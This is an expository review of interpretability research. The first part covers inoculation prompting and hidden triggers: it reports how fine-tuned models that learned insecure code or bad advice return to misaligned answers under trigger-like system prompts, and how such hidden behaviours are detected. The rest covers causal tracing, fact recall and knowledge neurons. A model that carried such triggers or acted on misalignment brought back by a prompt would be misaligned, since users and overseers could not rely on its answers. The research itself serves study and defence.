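A small example shows how this could happen in an MLP layer. Suppose one coordinate of a hidden state is 1 when the prompt mentions role-play, and another is 1 when it mentions unexpected characters. The inoculation prompt gives (1, 1) and an empty system prompt gives (0, 0). Training could produce a neuron with the key (1, 0), which responds to role-play, or (0, 1), which responds to unexpected characters. Either neuron distinguishes the inoculation prompt from an empty one. But the instruction to be funny gives (1, 0) and activates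 only the first neuron, while the instruction never to adopt unexpected characters gives (0, 1) and activates only the second.

Both new prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the inoculation prompt, so similarity can't predict which of them will work in a given model. If the key a training run produces depends on chance, models from otherwise identical runs will respond to different prompts, as Dubiński and colleagues observed. This explanation applies the key-matching claim to a trigger, and it remains a conjecture for GPT-4.1 because outside researchers can't look for such neurons without access to the weights.

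The shared feature can be very general. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also gave misaligned answers under "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The truth-seeking prompt did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version fine-tuned on secure code.

### A neutral fact and an invented token

A 2026 experiment with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct included inoculation prompts unrelated to the training data. One model learned to give bad medical advice under system prompts stating three neutral facts, such as "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all." Without an added system prompt, 0.4% of its answers to general questions were then misaligned, compared with 22.6% when the training facts were restored. Facts absent from training brought back misaligned answers about as often. The rate was 23.8% with a sentence about the Sahara,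 17.3% with one about piano keys, and 24.5% with a much longer statement about continental drift. The original model gave no misaligned answers under any of these new prompts.

The model had apparently learned to respond to any factual statement in the system prompt. An instruction to use complete sentences produced the behaviour only 0.3% of the time, but it was the only new instruction tested, so the dividing line may not be between factual statements and instructions. Similarity of topic doesn't explain the result, since piano keys and Icelandic mosquitoes have little in common.

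The same experiment shows why the original model is an essential control. A second model had "You are a malicious, evil assistant" as its inoculation prompt, and 36.8% of its answers were misaligned when that prompt was restored. With the same prompt, 39.7% of the original model's answers were misaligned, although it had never seen the bad medical advice, so the 36.8% figure doesn't show that the prompt brought back behaviour learned in fine-tuning.

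An invented token offers a different kind of test, because it has no meaning before training. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, added a "quarantine" token to the vocabulary of a Nemotron model with 120 billion weights. They trained the model on documents in which AI systems behave badly only in a special mode named by this token. Next they fine-tuned it on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with system prompts that placed it in that mode. Finally they tested it with four system prompts that used ordinary words instead of the token:

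| System prompt | Misaligned answers to requests for advice | Misaligned answers in other tests |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 21% | 17% |
| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| The same, "in simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, all four prompts produced rates of 0% for advice and 2% for the other tests. The three modes therefore gained their effect through fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning prompts named the mode with a different token. Training may have moved that token's input embedding close to that of the ordinary word "quarantine", so input similarity could still contribute to the effect.

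The test also lacks a prompt such as "You are an AI assistant in cheerful mode", so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from the idea of a testing environment and how much from the phrase "in … mode". The choice of word seems to matter, since "quarantine" produced 13 percentage points more misaligned advice than "sandbox" in an otherwise identical sentence. When O'Brien and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning instead, the behaviour often still returned after they negated the training prompt or replaced the token with English synonyms. The strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

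### Similarity of text and similarity of hidden states

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, found that similarity to the text of the inoculation prompt predicts only part of a new prompt's effect. Prompts were more likely to bring back the suppressed behaviour if they produced hidden states similar to those produced by the inoculation prompt.

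The hidden-state-similarity claim predicts this pattern. It could also reconcile the two persona experiments. If fine-tuning made GPT-4.1 sensitive to a well-known person of the 20th century in one case and to the mention of role-play in the other, hidden states could reflect both differences. A fixed measure of text similarity could not reflect them, because it doesn't depend on what GPT-4.1 has learned.

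*Inoculation Prompting* provides independent evidence that the effect of a prompt depends on more than its text. It tested an instruction that made sense only to a model that knew a certain invented fact. The instruction worked as an inoculation prompt after the model had learned the fact through fine-tuning, but not before. The text was the same both times, so the difference must have come from how the model processed it.

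How informative the correlation is depends on which hidden states are compared. Two prompts that both lead to "Hitler" are likely to have similar final hidden states just before the answer, whatever mechanism produced them. Similarity in an early layer, or in the model before fine-tuning, would be a more useful predictor because it would precede the behaviour.

Hidden states can also change when a prompt contains only part of the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model with a hidden behaviour triggered by expressions of obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers divided test prompts into 518 groups of ten and used cosine distance to score how far each group's hidden states diverged from a reference. Prompts that mentioned Harry Potter without obsession scored 6.2 standard deviations above the average group,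 and prompts that expressed obsession with another fictional franchise scored 3.0 above it.

Similarity cannot be the only factor either, since the exact training prompt has a stronger effect in some models than in others. Dubiński and colleagues collected deliberately wrong trivia answers from five models and ranked them by the probability DeepSeek-V3.1 assigned them before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers of each rank, always with the same inoculation prompt. When that prompt was restored, the copies gave misaligned answers 0.2% of the time after training on the most probable answers, 8.7% after training on the fourth most probable, and 7.4% after training on the least probable. More surprising examples thus tended to make the prompt a stronger trigger, which is consistent with the explanation in *Inoculation Prompting*.

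### From triggers to stored knowledge

To show that similar hidden states cause the behaviour, researchers would need to intervene on those states, for example by patching hidden states from the inoculation prompt into a run with a neutral prompt. If the patch brought the behaviour back in the fine-tuned model but had no effect in the original model, that would be good evidence that fine-tuning had taught the model to respond to those states.

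The Qwen2.5-14B experiment identified a direction in the hidden states that separates a misaligned model, fine-tuned without inoculation, from the original. Removing this direction reduced the misaligned model's rate of misaligned answers from 24.9% to 3.9%, while removing a random direction of the same size reduced it only to 21.1%. When the inoculated models received their training prompts again, their hidden states moved about halfway back towards the misaligned model's along this direction. But adding the direction to the inoculated models' hidden states made their answers incoherent before half became misaligned. The direction therefore contributes to the behaviour in the misaligned model, but the experiment did not show that it triggers the behaviour in the inoculated models.

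Even a proven switch might be weak evidence about knowledge from pretraining, the original training on huge amounts of text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared each of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with its original model. For each pair, it averaged the difference in hidden states over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. Adding this average difference to the hidden states of a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking made that model answer unrelated requests with text about cakes.

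The fine-tuning had therefore changed the hidden states even for text unrelated to baking. The study attributes these changes to a form of overfitting, because every training example shared the same theme. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed them. A fact a model learned among billions of unrelated sentences is unlikely to affect its hidden states so widely, so triggers from narrow fine-tuning may be unusually broad and easy to detect.

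Evidence also suggests that triggers use parts of the model that serve ordinary prompts. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied models trained to change the language of their output when given a trigger. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the attention heads that mattered for a trigger overlapped with those that normally encode its language by 0.33 to 0.43. (For two sets of ten heads, this would mean five or six in common.) The heads' outputs were also more similar for a trigger and its own language than for two different languages. A trigger for German can apparently rely on heads that already help the model write German. But the output's language is, again, a much broader property than a particular fact.

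## Tracing how a fact is retrieved by intervening on the computation

To trace how a model retrieves a fact it learned in pretraining, researchers damage, block or replace hidden states while it answers, and see which changes make the correct answer disappear or return. These experiments have produced a fairly detailed account of how a prompt about the Space Needle leads to "Seattle". The last token of the subject's name is very important in that account.

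### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a form of activation patching called causal tracing. It runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The clean run saves every hidden state. The corrupted run adds random noise to the input embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually makes the model lose the answer. The last run repeats the corrupted one but restores a single saved hidden state, at one token position and layer. The indirect effect of that state is

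P(answer, corrupted run with the state restored) − P(answer, corrupted run)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring one state raised that probability to 0.401, the state's indirect effect would be 0.4.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring states in the last layers at the final token recovered much of this loss, as expected, because the model computes its answer from these states. Restoring middle-layer states at the subject's last token also recovered much of it. Restoring just the state after layer 15 at that token recovered 8.7 points on average. At the same token, restoring only MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points,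 compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

Meng and colleagues then restored a state in a low layer while holding the later MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values, and the restored state lost its effect. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead made no comparable difference. They proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model receive a state that identifies the subject and add stored properties of the subject to it. Attention later copies these properties to the end of the prompt, on their account.

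### From the subject's name to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out the order of events. (Mor Geva also led the 2020 study of MLP keys and values.) They used about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, all of which the model answered correctly. The prompts came from CounterFact, a dataset of simple factual statements that Meng and colleagues had built. For "Beats Music is owned by", the account that emerged from this and related work has four steps:

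1. Attention heads in early layers gather information about the whole name at its last token, "Music".
2. Early MLP layers add many attributes of Beats Music to the hidden state at that token.
3. Information about the relation, "is owned by", reaches the final token.
4. Attention heads in upper layers use the state at the final token to extract the requested attribute, "Apple", from the state at "Music".

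The evidence for the order of the last two steps comes from attention knockout, which sets chosen attention scores to minus infinity so that softmax gives them zero weight. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the final token to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, and the critical layers were earlier.

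To see what the model had added at the subject's last token, they multiplied the hidden state there by the unembedding matrix and took the 50 top-ranked tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". They counted how many of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of the subject's input embeddings, it was 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. This is direct evidence against the input-similarity claim, because the input vectors it compares don't yet contain most of what the model will retrieve about the subject.

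Removing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers at this position cut the share of attributes by about 88%, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. Most of the attributes therefore depend on the MLP layers, as the key-matching claim predicts. The unembedding matrix decodes early hidden states poorly, so the rise through the layers may be partly an artefact. The removal experiment is less affected because it always measured the effect at the same upper layer.

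For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, attention extracted the model's answer at the final token, meaning that the answer ranked first in the output of at least one layer's attention heads. The same answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention does more than copy the most prominent attribute. Attention heads also seem to store some of the knowledge. In 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the fixed matrices of a single head linked a token of the subject's name to the answer.

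### Loading attributes before selecting one

In this account, loading knowledge about a subject is separate from selecting the piece that the prompt asks for. When the subject comes first, the two steps have to be separate because the architecture prevents the hidden state at "Music" from depending on later tokens. That state is the same whether the prompt continues with "is owned by" or "was founded in", so the early MLP layers have to load both the owner and the founding date before the model has processed the question.

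When the relation comes first, as in "The capital of France is", the model could load only the capital when it reaches "France". Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested something close to this. They ran the names of almost 40,000 places through Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the hidden state at the name's last token. In the largest model, the probes explained about 91% of the variation for places they had not been trained on. Asking "What is the latitude and longitude of" before the name made "little to no difference" to accuracy, so the model seems to load the location whether or not the prompt requests it. Putting ten random tokens before the name reduced accuracy, so context can still interfere with loading.

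Despite equal probe accuracy, the question might still have emphasized the location, making it easier for later attention heads to extract.

Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, found that LLaDA-8B combines the subject and relation before looking up a fact, whereas some other models load facts about the subject first and select among them later. LLaDA-8B fills in masked words, and every position can attend to tokens on both sides. Attention in its first layer copies the wording of the relation into the subject's position, and the next eight MLP layers look up the fact from the combined state. Restoring the first layer's attention output recovered 24% of the probability lost through corruption, restoring the eight MLP outputs recovered 78%, and restoring both recovered 94%. When the subject's tokens could attend only to the words of the relation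 in the first layer, 84% of that layer's attention effect remained. In this kind of model, two wordings of a question produce different lookup states from the start.

In models that read only earlier text, the relation has to influence the final token by another route. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, looked for the relation just before the model names its object, such as the child in a sentence about a parent. They trained linear probes to tell five relations apart, using five examples of each. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes that used each attention head's output separately were 91.09% accurate, compared with 86.79% for probes that used the hidden state after attention. Restricting the probes to what each head had read from the last token of the subject's name lowered accuracy to 64.59%.

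Guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the subject's token supplies some information about the relation, possibly because the heads have already extracted the answer. An answer that is a person's name, for example, suggests "child" rather than "country". But much of the signal comes from other tokens and is spread over many heads, much like the task signal that function vectors capture. These probes show where the relation can be read, but they don't show whether the model uses it.

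### Minimal computation paths

The early tracing studies averaged over many facts, so they don't show how many layers a single fact needs. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched for the layers that must process the subject's tokens before a model can give one particular answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 CounterFact prompts each, all with correct one-token answers.

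One of the search's two operations, *lock*, copies the subject's hidden state after one layer into every higher layer at the same position. Later tokens can still read the state, but further processing at the subject has no effect. The computation at the subject is complete at the earliest layer where locking preserves the answer.

*Isolate* tests which of the layers up to that point are needed. It passes the subject's state directly from one chosen layer to the next chosen layer. In the layers between them, it inserts states from a prompt about another subject with a different answer, so those layers give later tokens only misleading information.

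In the worked example, the prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and the answer is "German". The inserted states come from the same prompt about Bill Gates, for which the answer is "English". Locking first works at layer 9. The next step is to find the largest possible jump from Merkel's input embedding. The model answers "English" when the embedding goes straight into layer 5, so this jump skips something essential. A jump to layer 4 gives "German". From the output of layer 4, the next jump can go to layer 8. Processing Merkel's name thus requires layers 4 and 8 but not 5, 6 or 7. In general, the search stops when it reaches the layer found by locking, or earlier if locking the latest output already gives the answer.

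Hochman and colleagues then repeated the search without requiring the path to end by the layer they had identified through locking. For most facts, they found a different, deeper path that also led to the right answer.

| Average or share | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Layer at which the computation is complete | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Length of the path, including the input embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
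| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Layer at which the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Layers skipped by the alternative path | 6.46 | 10.4 |

The arithmetic supports the two values of 7.97 for Qwen, which could otherwise look like a copying error. If layer numbers start at 0, a path that ends at layer 4 without skipping any layers has six steps, counting the input embedding and five layers. The length is therefore the last layer's number plus 2, minus the number of skipped layers. For Llama this gives 4.61 + 2 − 0.7 = 5.91, and for Qwen 7.97 + 2 − 2.0 = 7.97. Qwen's two values match because its paths skip two layers on average. The same formula gives the correct length for Llama's alternative paths, but for Qwen's it gives 9.66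 rather than 10.47. The published averages don't explain this discrepancy.

Even the state at the end of a path often isn't enough by itself to produce the right answer. When the researchers gave this state to all higher layers but replaced everything below with the other subject's states, Llama kept the right answer for only 55.5% of facts and Qwen for 44%. Later tokens apparently also use the subject's state from earlier layers. In half of Llama's main paths, at least one layer had to supply information to later tokens directly. About 15% of all paths needed this as early as layer 0, before the model should have computed anything specific to the fact.

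The alternative paths are strong evidence against a fact having one location, but Hochman and colleagues caution that the model may not use these deeper layers to process the subject in an ordinary run. How deep the alternative paths go also depends on the intervention. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with the subject's own most recent state instead of another subject's, the main paths hardly changed, but Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93.

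### When a model recognises the subject too late

If early layers load most facts, a model should have trouble recalling facts about a subject that it identifies only in later layers. Vision-language models provide a natural experiment. Many combine an already trained language model with an image encoder and a small adapter that turns the encoder's output into vectors for the language model. The facts are in the language model's weights whether the subject is given as a name or as a picture.

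*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 vision-language models on the same factual questions in two forms, one with a picture of the subject and one with its name in the text. In one example, the model sees a picture of the Perito Moreno Glacier and has to say which country it is in. The researchers discarded every case in which the model could not name the pictured subject, then scored 1,000 questions per model. Eleven models did worse with pictures than with names. LLaVA-MORE-8B scored 23% with pictures, while the language model it was built from scored 41% with names. Gemma-3-12B, which was trained on images and text together from the start, scored 40% either way.

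Next they estimated which layers contributed to correct answers, using gradients to approximate activation patching. When the subject was given by name, all the language models used early layers at the subject's tokens and later layers at the final token. When the subject was shown in a picture, three LLaVA models used only the later layers at the final token, while Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both.

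Linear probes suggested why. They could reliably identify the pictured object from the first layers in Gemma and Qwen, but only from the middle-to-late layers in the LLaVA models. By the time a LLaVA model has a usable representation of the glacier, the computation has passed the MLP layers that would have added "Argentina".

To test this causally, Venhoff and colleagues collected 100 questions for each LLaVA model. The original language model answered these questions correctly when given the name, but the LLaVA model answered them wrongly when given the picture. They saved the early MLP outputs at the name's tokens and inserted them into the run with the picture. A picture has no name tokens, so they used gradients to choose where to insert the outputs. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they chose the position at random.

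The patch shows that the missing MLP outputs matter, but it is weaker evidence about timing, because those outputs may already contain the answer. Back-patching tests timing more directly by copying the picture's own later hidden states into earlier layers, so that those layers can process the subject after it has been recognised. It corrected only 13%. Late recognition may be only part of the problem, or the later states may be in a form that the early layers can't use.

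Asking the models to reason in writing before they answered also helped in most cases. The timing explanation predicts this, because a written name passes through the early layers as text. With pictures, Pixtral-12B improved from 36% to 48% and LLaVA-1.5-13B from 28% to 37%, but LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 19% to 18%.

These results limit the hidden-state-similarity claim. A picture and a name could produce similar states in a late layer but different answers, because the weights that hold the fact are in earlier layers. The alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found may explain why the failure is only partial. LLaVA-MORE is built on a version of Llama 3.1 8B, which for many facts can complete the computation well after its usual layer.

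### Recall sites in different model families

Early MLP layers may not play the same role in every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traced 100 facts in each of 17 models. Restoring early MLP outputs at the subject's last token had a large effect in GPT and Llama models. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built from Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect.

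Other tests gave less clear results. Choe and colleagues restored the subject's state, then disabled either attention or the MLP at the layer where that component's effect was most concentrated. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, disabling attention reduced the restored effect by only 8%, while disabling the MLP reduced it by 84%. Yet removing the attention outputs of five consecutive early layers greatly reduced the number of relevant words that could be read from the subject's state.

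Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store much of their factual knowledge in early attention layers, but the results also fit a more modest reading, in which early attention assembles the subject's name and the MLP layers still supply the facts. If attention can't bring the rest of "Space Needle" to its last token, the MLP layers there receive only part of the name. The division between model families also has exceptions. Llama-3.2-3B depended on early attention in the removal test, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built from Qwen gave inconsistent results.

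### Self-repair and guesswork

Interventions can underestimate a component's contribution because the rest of the model adjusts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer during factual recall, another layer compensated. A component may therefore contribute to an answer even if removing it leaves the answer intact. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such repair across model families and sizes, though it was incomplete and varied between prompts.

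Researchers often restore several layers at once because single layers have small effects, but this can create the opposite error. In LLaDA-8B, restoring ten neighbouring layers at a time gave two peaks, one in the early layers and one around layers 18 to 25, which looked like a second retrieval site. But when Guo and colleagues tested single layers, no MLP layer in either peak had an effect above about 0.03. The later peak was the sum of many small, redundant contributions.

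The choice of prompts may matter even more. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have learned this fact or be guessing from her Swedish-sounding name. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) examined the 1,209 CounterFact prompts behind the GPT-2 XL results. The researchers judged that the model probably relied on such shortcuts for 510 of them, and that 365 were about subjects too obscure for it to have memorised.

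New prompt sets separate exact recall, shortcuts and guesswork. The exact recall set covers well-known subjects and includes only prompts where the model's answer is correct, stays the same across paraphrases and doesn't match any known shortcut. The shortcut set uses invented names, about which the model could not have learned any facts. The guesswork set contains prompts where the answer is of the right type but changes with the wording.

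Only exact recall produced the clear peak at the subject's last token in the middle MLP layers. Blocking attention to the subject in these cases lowered the answer's probability by 80%, more than in the original study. With invented names, no single position was decisive, and blocking attention to the subject did not lower the answer's probability. This strengthens the 2022 account for facts that the model has learned, but the account doesn't describe every correct answer. When Saynova and colleagues mixed the three kinds of prompts in equal parts, the average showed the peak, although two thirds of the prompts did not show it on their own.

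This complicates the results on minimal paths, which also rely on correct answers to CounterFact prompts. Some very short paths may reflect guesses based on the name rather than retrieval. The answer "German" for Angela Merkel could be such a guess.

### Facts can be edited where tracing does not find them

If tracing shows where a fact is stored, changing the weights there should be the best way to change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested their account with an editing method called ROME, which treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as a memory. The key k is the vector of neuron outputs at the subject's last token, averaged over several contexts, and the value v is a vector chosen to make the model give the new answer. In a simplified form that leaves out a correction for common directions, ROME changes the matrix W to

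W_new = W + (v − Wk)k^T / (k·k)

After the edit, W_new k = v, so the subject's key retrieves the new value. Suppose k = (1, 0), the old value Wk is (2, 0) and the new value v is (0, 3). The edit adds (−2, 3) to the output for k, half of that to the output for the key (0.5, 1), and nothing to the output for (0, 1), which is perpendicular to k. The edit's effect on another prompt therefore depends on the inner product of that prompt's key with k.

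ROME works well, but not because tracing finds the right layer to edit. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. At layer 6, the default for ROME, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

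Part of the reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation to explain. But the mismatch also appeared with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where tracing explained at most 3.2% more of the variation. Tracing explained the most when the edit copied the set-up of causal tracing by training the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject.

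Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. In a related explanation, Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit succeeds if it changes any stage the subject's state must pass through, wherever the fact came from. Under either explanation, a successful edit shows that a layer can control the answer, but not that the layer stored the original fact.

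Edits also show how narrow such an association can be. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) tested ROME on GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 7B. The edits reliably changed the target sentence but did much worse when the test used a synonym or reversed the relation. The paper concludes that ROME changes patterns of words rather than factual knowledge. The equation predicts the failure on reversed relations. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, it attaches the new value to a key produced at "Canada", and a prompt that starts from "Rome" and asks for the country doesn't produce that key.

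## Whether rewordings of a question use the same neurons

Tracing can narrow the recall of a fact to a few layers, but each layer contains thousands of neurons. If a model always retrieves a fact through the same keys, "The capital of France is" and "France's capital city is" should lead to "Paris" through largely the same neurons. Testing this requires neuron attribution, which estimates each neuron's contribution to the answer, rather than a count of active neurons like the one Kervadec and colleagues made.

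### How attribution finds knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made such estimates with a method called integrated gradients. It raises a neuron's output gradually from zero to its normal value and adds up the resulting changes in the probability of the correct answer:

score = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal output on the prompt, P(w) is the probability of the correct answer when the researchers set that output to w, and P′ is the slope of P. In practice, they averaged the slope at 20 evenly spaced points.

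Suppose that the neuron's normal output, w̄, is 2, and that the probability P rises from 0.3 to 0.7 as the output goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 0.7. The slope is zero at the normal output, so a score based only on that slope would be zero and miss the neuron's effect. The integral gives 0.4. Because the formula changes only this neuron's output, the exact score is P(w̄) − P(0), which is how much the probability would fall if the output were zero.

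Dai and colleagues applied this to BERT, a model that fills in blanks, using 27,738 facts with about nine wordings each. For each wording, they selected the neurons at the blank that scored above 20% of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons selected for most of a fact's wordings, adjusting the required share until an average of two to five neurons remained per fact. They called these knowledge neurons, and most were in the top layers. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 of them on average, and facts about different relations shared almost none.

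Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by a relative 29% on average, and doubling their outputs raised it by 31%. The same changes had almost no effect when the researchers chose neurons by how active they were. Attribution therefore finds neurons that influence the answer, but this procedure can't show whether rewordings share them, because it is based on the assumption that they do and discards neurons that matter for only one or two wordings.

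A test on text from the web avoids part of this problem. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 when the text contained the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 when it contained the subject but not the answer, with a random word blanked out. The neurons therefore respond to many new wordings. But BERT was predicting a different word in the second case, so some neurons may respond to the expected word rather than to the fact.

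### A consistency score for rewordings

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, dropped the assumption and identified neurons separately for each wording of 27,610 facts. They measured agreement with a consistency score:

consistency = (neurons found for more than one wording) / (neurons found for any wording)

Suppose attribution finds neurons 1, 2 and 3 for "The capital of France is", neurons 2, 3 and 4 for "France's capital city is", and neurons 3, 5 and 6 for "France has its capital in". Two of the six neurons found, 2 and 3, appear for more than one wording, so the score is 2/6, or 0.33. A stricter score that counted only neurons found for all three wordings would be 1/6, or 0.17. Chen and colleagues chose the lenient score to allow for errors in attribution.

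A fact counted as inconsistent if it scored below 0.1. In Llama-3-8B, between 82% and 85% of facts were inconsistent, depending on which of three attribution methods was used, and 77% were inconsistent under all three. The inconsistent facts scored 0.03 on average. Fewer facts were inconsistent under all three methods in Llama-2-7B (55%) and GPT-2 (42%).

The wordings in this dataset are short and share the subject's name, as in "X is a member of Y" and "X is affiliated with Y". If the scores are right, the model often uses different neurons to reach the same answer for prompts that share many input embeddings, which is a problem for the input-similarity claim. The experiment did not compare hidden states, so it doesn't test the hidden-state-similarity claim. The scores conflict most directly with the idea that a fact has one fixed set of keys.

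### Erasing one wording's neurons

A low score could also come from faulty attribution. Suppose the same five neurons produce a fact under every wording, but attribution also picks out 45 irrelevant neurons for each wording, with no overlap between wordings. Three wordings then give 5 + 3 × 45 = 140 neurons, of which only five recur, so the score is 5/140, or about 0.036. The fact would count as inconsistent even though the same five neurons produced it each time.

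Erasure can separate these possibilities. If one wording's set contains the five neurons that matter, setting their weights to zero should also make the model fail on the other wordings. Chen and colleagues tried this in Llama-3-8B:

| Facts | Neurons erased | Wrong on the original wording | Wrong on other wordings | Same answer to unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
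| Consistent | Those of one wording | 28% | 30% | 83% | 4% |
| Inconsistent | Those of one wording | 34% | 4% | 90% | 5% |
| Consistent | Those of all wordings | 30% | 35% | 80% | 18% |
| Inconsistent | Those of all wordings | 36% | 40% | 50% | 105% |
| Inconsistent | Those with high, steady scores across wordings | 34% | 30% | 88% | 9% |

The damage carried over fully to other wordings for consistent facts, but hardly at all for inconsistent ones. The example with five fixed neurons can't explain the “hardly at all” result, which is the best evidence in the study that rewordings can depend on different neurons. Erasing the neurons of every wording did affect the other wordings, but it also doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text and changed half its answers to unrelated questions, so those failures are weak evidence about the fact itself.

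Even on the original wording, Llama still answered correctly about two thirds of the time after the erasure, so the erased neurons were often unnecessary. The error rates are one minus the accuracy after the edit, so a question the model already got wrong before the edit would count as a successful erasure.

The last row of the table complicates the conclusion. Chen and colleagues averaged each neuron's score over all the wordings, subtracted a penalty for variation, and erased the neurons with the highest results. For the same inconsistent facts, errors on other wordings rose from 4% to 30%, with little damage elsewhere. They present this as an application of their theory, but the result also suggests that many inconsistent facts have neurons that matter for several wordings, and that looking at one wording at a time misses them. The chosen set may instead combine neurons that each matter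 for a different wording, although the penalty makes this less likely.

### Attention as the selector

Chen and colleagues propose that knowledge neurons are tied to a query rather than to a fact, and that attention selects the neurons for each query. They call this query localization. To test the role of attention, they found tokens that receive a lot of attention from a given head, then strengthened or suppressed that attention. Suppressing it lowered the probability of the correct answer and the activation of the knowledge neurons for the wording being tested. The activation of randomly chosen neurons and of the neurons for other wordings changed little.

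The intervention was very broad. A token qualified if it received more than 30% of the average attention per token in a head, so the qualifying tokens together received at least 70% of all attention in the model. Disrupting that much attention would impair almost any computation that depends on the prompt, although the other neurons changed little, which shows some specificity.

The architecture also guarantees some effect of this kind, because information about the question reaches the answer's position only through attention. Query localization is therefore compatible with the key-matching claim and conflicts only with the further assumption that the same neurons fire for every wording.

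### How far to trust the attributions

The size of the inconsistent class depends on the threshold. Chen and colleagues set it to 0.1 by hand and also tried Otsu's method, which finds the cut that best separates a set of numbers into two groups. For Llama-3-8B, Otsu's method gave a threshold of about 0.08, at which 70% of facts were inconsistent according to all three attribution methods. But with the hand-set threshold, the consistent facts had average consistency scores of only 0.16 to 0.19. So more than four fifths of the neurons found for a typical consistent fact appeared for just one wording, and a threshold of 0.3 would have put most facts in the inconsistent class.

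Chen and colleagues also report a highly significant difference between the scores of the two classes, but this adds no evidence because they defined the classes by those scores. The agreement between methods is weak support too, since all three are versions of integrated gradients and may share the same errors. However, Llama-3-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so two random sets of 50 would almost never have a neuron in common, and even a score of 0.03 is well above chance. The overlap between neurons found for unrelated facts would be a more informative baseline than random sets.

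Such rankings are noisy, especially further down. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) compared two versions of one attribution method on the same model and prompts. They shared 42 of their top 50 neurons, but only 356 of their top 1,024. As a share of all the neurons on either list, the overlap was 72% for the short lists and 21% for the long ones. The neurons at the top of a ranking are thus fairly reliable, but a threshold that admits many neurons would produce low consistency even if the model did exactly the same thing each time. The choice of comparison point is another source of noise. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that attribution methods were less consistent across tasks at recovering neurons already known to matter when the comparison point was an output of zero, as it is in Dai and colleagues' formula.

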